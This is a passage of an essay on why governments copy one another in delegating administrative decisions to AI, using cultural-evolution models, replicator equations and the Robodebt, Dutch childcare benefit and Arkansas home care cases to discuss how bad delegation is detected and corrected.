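So states probably copy one another faster than firms close, and far faster than states cease to exist. But firms copy one another too, so states won't necessarily delegate to AI sooner than firms do.

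### Villages and clans

Research on small societies has found a similar difference between copying and elimination. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, show that imitation can quickly spread a norm that benefits a group, even if the norm is unpleasant for the first person to follow it. Collins (2012), in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, explains the model using its example of villages that either tolerate drinking or disapprove of it. People are more comfortable if they share their neighbours' view, but the disapproving villages drink less and do better overall.

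A lone puritan in a tolerant village does badly, so the norm can't spread from a few scattered converts. But people in a village next to a puritan one see how well their neighbours are doing, and some copy them. Once enough have done so, disapproval becomes the comfortable view there too, and the same process starts in the next village. Boyd and colleagues point out that this spread depends on people copying their neighbours. If they copy people from anywhere, the converts are too thinly scattered to change any one village.

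In a 1995 study of highland New Guinea, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the slower route, the extinction of whole groups. Clans there often fought, and defeated clans could break up. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the share of clans the study found to disappear in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% among different peoples, with a median of 16.7%. That median is about 0.7% a year, somewhat above the rate in Fazal's full count for states between 1816 and 1945. If every clan that disappeared lacked some useful custom, the custom would take about 600 years to spread from 10% to 90% of clans. Soltis and his colleagues estimated 500 to 1,000 years for a single trait.

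Even that may be too fast. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) acknowledge in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the fighting favoured. Turchin adds that larger groups disappeared much more slowly than clans. The island still has more than a thousand languages, so whole language groups can't have replaced one another often.

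These studies are about small societies, so the number of years they report doesn't apply to states. A villager can stop drinking tonight, whereas a benefits office needs a budget, a contract and perhaps a new law to change what it does. But one minister can change how a million claims are decided.

Boyd and Richerson call both routes group selection, though Collins thinks they use the term too loosely. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* separates processes that act on groups, such as conquest, from people's decisions about whose behaviour to copy. This matters for AI because evidence and argument can change a decision to copy but can't save a state that is already losing a war.

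### Can governments tell what works?

In the replicator equation, $D$ is the difference in results that governments perceive. If they get its sign wrong, a harmful practice spreads as fast as a good one.

Sharman doubts that rulers learned much from war, since the evidence it gave them was rare and confusing. He names five conditions for learning: regular feedback, slow change, simple causes, an incentive to learn and the ability to carry out reform. AI in administration meets some of these conditions better than war does.

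A benefits office decides thousands of claims a week, so it gets plenty of feedback, but much of it is misleading. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year, of whom 100 appeal and 80 win. The office's records show 80 errors, and the other 920 wrongful refusals look like correct decisions that saved money. To find such errors, the office would need experienced caseworkers to reassess a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers.

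AI models change quickly, which makes it harder for governments to learn about them. A careful trial might take two years, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model. A government that waits for good evidence will therefore learn about old software, but acting at once means relying mainly on other people's enthusiasm.

An office can measure the effect of an AI system fairly easily by sending it a random half of its claims and comparing the results with the other half. Generals cannot run such an experiment with wars. Most reports from other countries are less useful than this test, because an office that became faster after adopting AI may have changed several other things at the same time.

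Incentives are a bigger problem. The Emirates grades its ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former officials, criticised the plan in a 2026 opinion article, calling speed of adoption "a vendor's metric". In any country, a minister who has announced a new system has little to gain from proving that it refuses the wrong people. Her political opponents have a good reason to look for such errors, but they may not have access to the data.

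Countries differ most in their ability to carry out reform. A rich country with complete digital records can act on what it learns, but one with paper records may reach the right conclusion and still be unable to act on it.

Governments can learn fairly well whether AI makes decisions faster and cheaper, but much less well whether the decisions are right. Market selection doesn't reliably weed out bad decisions either, because a firm can profit by treating some customers badly. But a firm that misjudges its results eventually runs out of money, even if no one there admits the mistake, whereas officials can go on believing in a bad system for as long as taxpayers fund it.

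### Following the prestigious and the majority

When results are hard to judge, it makes sense to copy whoever seems successful or to do what most others do. Richerson and colleagues regard both as useful shortcuts that spare people the burden of testing options themselves, but they accept that copying can also spread behaviour that harms those who adopt it.

One reason is that success has many causes. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, a field study in the Amazon, points out that people may copy any norm of a successful or prestigious group, including norms that had nothing to do with its success. The Emirates owes much of its wealth to oil and trade, not to the AI agents that other governments might copy. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh nevertheless expect other governments to feel pressure to follow, because the country presents itself as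 a digital model.

Luck can also mislead copiers. Boyd and colleagues suggest that defeat in the Second World War turned the Japanese away from militarism. But they think the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway could easily have gone the other way, and the Japanese might then have concluded that militarism works. Similarly, one well-known AI project that succeeds by luck could persuade dozens of governments to copy it, and one public failure could deter them from a sound idea.

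Copying the majority has a different effect, because it favours whatever is already common. In the definition that Boyd and colleagues use, a person who sees three out of four people doing something is more than 75% likely to do it too. A simple way to add this to the replicator equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,[\,b+c\,(2x-1)\,]$$

where $b$ is the pull of the practice's results and $c$ is the pull of the majority. If $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.3, the bracket is negative whenever $x$ is below one third. A useful practice that only 20% of states have will therefore die out, although it gives better results. If $b$ is −0.1, so that the practice does harm, it still spreads once more than two thirds of states have it.

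Majority copying should therefore slow delegation to AI at first and speed it up later. It could also hold back good safeguards. If very few agencies test their reviewers with recommendations known to be wrong, an official who proposes such tests will have to explain why hardly any other agency uses them.

Firms copy each other too, but a whole industry that has copied a bad practice can still lose business to a newcomer that ignored it. States, by contrast, almost never face a newcomer.

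### What a visitor can see

Copying also passes on less than selection does, because people can copy only what they notice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with groups of fishers who share a territory. When one group puts radios on its boats, its neighbours can see the antennas and buy radios too. They can't see a good bookkeeping system from their boats, so they may never imitate it. It could still spread if groups without it tended to fail. Selection preserves everything a surviving organisation does, including habits its own members couldn't describe.

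Suppose a foreign delegation visits a benefits office that uses AI to decide claims and has cut its waiting time to a month. The office also has 30 experienced caseworkers who check a sample of decisions, and a manager who has learned which medical conditions the system misreads. The visitors go home and buy the same software. They may not copy the checking, since nobody showed it to them and it seems only to add to the cost.

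Software is an important exception to the idea that copying changes only appearances. A copied budget law changes little if officials ignore it, but software does part of the work itself. A government that installs the software and dismisses the caseworkers has really delegated the decisions, even if it has copied none of the habits that made delegation safe elsewhere.

### What stopped three failures

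Bad delegation sometimes ends, and the best-known examples come from Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas. None involved modern AI agents, and Australia's Robodebt was little more than arithmetic, but in each case software largely determined what officials would once have worked out themselves.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several Robodebt cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few people heard of the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them. The government finally conceded in 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. By then it had pursued about 433,000 people under the scheme. A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022, which found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The agency that ran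 it, now called Services Australia, still pays the country's benefits.

The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to pick out risky applications for childcare benefit. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the model had chosen them. Officials also applied the law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh therefore give the software too much of the blame when they say that the system wrongly accused about 35,000 families.

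Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, which criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. Rutte won the next election and became prime minister again. The finance ministry separated the benefits service from the tax authority, and the service went on paying childcare benefit.

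In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. Nurses had previously judged this case by case. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of her 56 hours a week. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued for a group of patients, and the lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. In 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in the patients' favour (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

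The following year a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the department hadn't given the public proper notice. The ruling was procedural, so the state was free to try again, and in 2019 the department introduced a different standardised assessment.

Correction took about two to seven years in these cases, which is very slow for someone who has lost her home care but far quicker than waiting for badly run states to disappear. It depended on claimants who could sue, lawyers who would represent them for free, and politicians who had to answer questions. Competitors played no part. A country without independent courts or a free press would probably have kept all three systems for longer. These are only the failures that came to light, and nobody knows how many other faulty systems are still in use.

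### The price of refusing

Unlike a firm with a cheaper rival, a state can usually refuse to delegate at a limited cost, which depends on the function.

Suppose an office decides a million benefit claims a year and each takes a caseworker an hour. If each caseworker works about 1,540 hours a year, the office needs 650 of them. At $80,000 each, they cost $52 million, or roughly a dollar a year for each person in a country of 50 million. AI can't save more than that on staff, so this is about the most money the country loses by keeping people in charge. If AI helps claimants send in twice as many claims, the cost doubles to two dollars. Claimants may also wait longer, which could matter more to them than the money.

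Refusing to delegate could cost much more in tax collection, where a missed fraud may be worth thousands of times an inspector's hourly pay. In air defence there may be no workable way to refuse, because hiring more people doesn't make any of them react faster.

Some governments already refuse by law to delegate certain decisions to machines. Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let a machine issue a decision without human involvement only if another law permits it and the decision requires no discretion or judgment. Many tax assessments qualify, but decisions that depend on weighing someone's circumstances do not. The law doesn't prevent an official from approving every recommendation she sees, so it stops open delegation better than gradual delegation. The rule can explain only a small part of German administration's reputation for slowness, because it still allows automated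 tax assessments.

Governments can also agree on limits, so that each loses less by refusing to delegate. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers public authorities' use of AI and requires safeguards for people whose rights the AI affects. It leaves countries much freedom in how they comply. But a country hardly needs an agreement for benefit decisions, because it loses little if its neighbours delegate them and it doesn't.

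### When refusing gets harder

The strongest reply is that refusing may be easy now but very hard later. If 8% of the 650 caseworkers leave each year and the office doesn't replace them, about 186 remain after 15 years, and most of them will not have decided a difficult claim for a long time. A government that then wanted people back in charge would have to hire and train hundreds of caseworkers, with few experienced colleagues to teach them, while a million claims a year kept arriving.

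If only one company's software can read the claims history, the office can't easily leave, so that company can raise its price or resist changes. A court that finds the system unlawful might also hesitate to switch it off if nothing else can pay people next week.

A government can prevent some of this fairly cheaply. If caseworkers in the example decided 5% of claims entirely by themselves, the office would need about 32 of them, at a cost of $2.6 million a year. They would maintain the skill and could train others, and their decisions would provide the random sample that the office needs to find the system's mistakes. But a finance minister cuts this sort of spending first when the system seems to be working well.

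Stronger states can also punish refusal. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A country whose government runs on American or Chinese AI systems could face similar threats if it tried to replace or restrict them. But so far, powerful states have put more effort into protecting their companies' sales and profits than into deciding whether other countries use caseworkers or machines to settle benefit claims.

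These objections show that copying can eventually become almost compulsory, but not that it starts out that way. In most civilian functions, a state that has not yet delegated can still refuse to do so with moderate losses, and its early choices about staff, contracts and data largely determine how much it would lose by refusing later.

### Who removes bad delegation?

When selection is weak, few states have to delegate to survive, but states that delegate badly can survive too.

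Suppose that delegation is harmful and raises a state's yearly risk of death by 0.001, which equals Sharman's figure for the total death rate of states. Governments don't realise the harm, and they copy delegation at a rate of 0.2 a year because it looks modern. The share $x$ of states that delegate then grows at the rate $(0.2-0.001)\,x(1-x)$. It takes about 22 years to rise from 10% to 90%, only about six weeks longer than it would without selection.

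Suppose that firms copy a harmful practice at the same rate, but that it raises their yearly risk of closure by 0.10. The practice then takes 44 years to spread instead of 22, which gives managers much more time to notice what is happening. If it also slows their growth by more than 0.10 a year, its share of sales falls from the start, even while firms keep copying it.

Market selection does not stop states from copying bad practices. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares the spread of learned behaviour to that of a virus, which can pass from one host to another whether or not it makes them ill. If bad delegation to AI spreads among states in this way, claimants, judges, auditors, journalists and voters will have to stop it.

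Delegation to AI can make it harder for a government to learn that its decisions are wrong. Appeals are one of the main ways it finds out. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a mother whose childcare benefit stops because of an AI agent's warning, and whose appeal passes from one automated system to another. If the same kind of software decides both the claim and the appeal, it may make the same mistake twice, and the office's records will then show a failed appeal.
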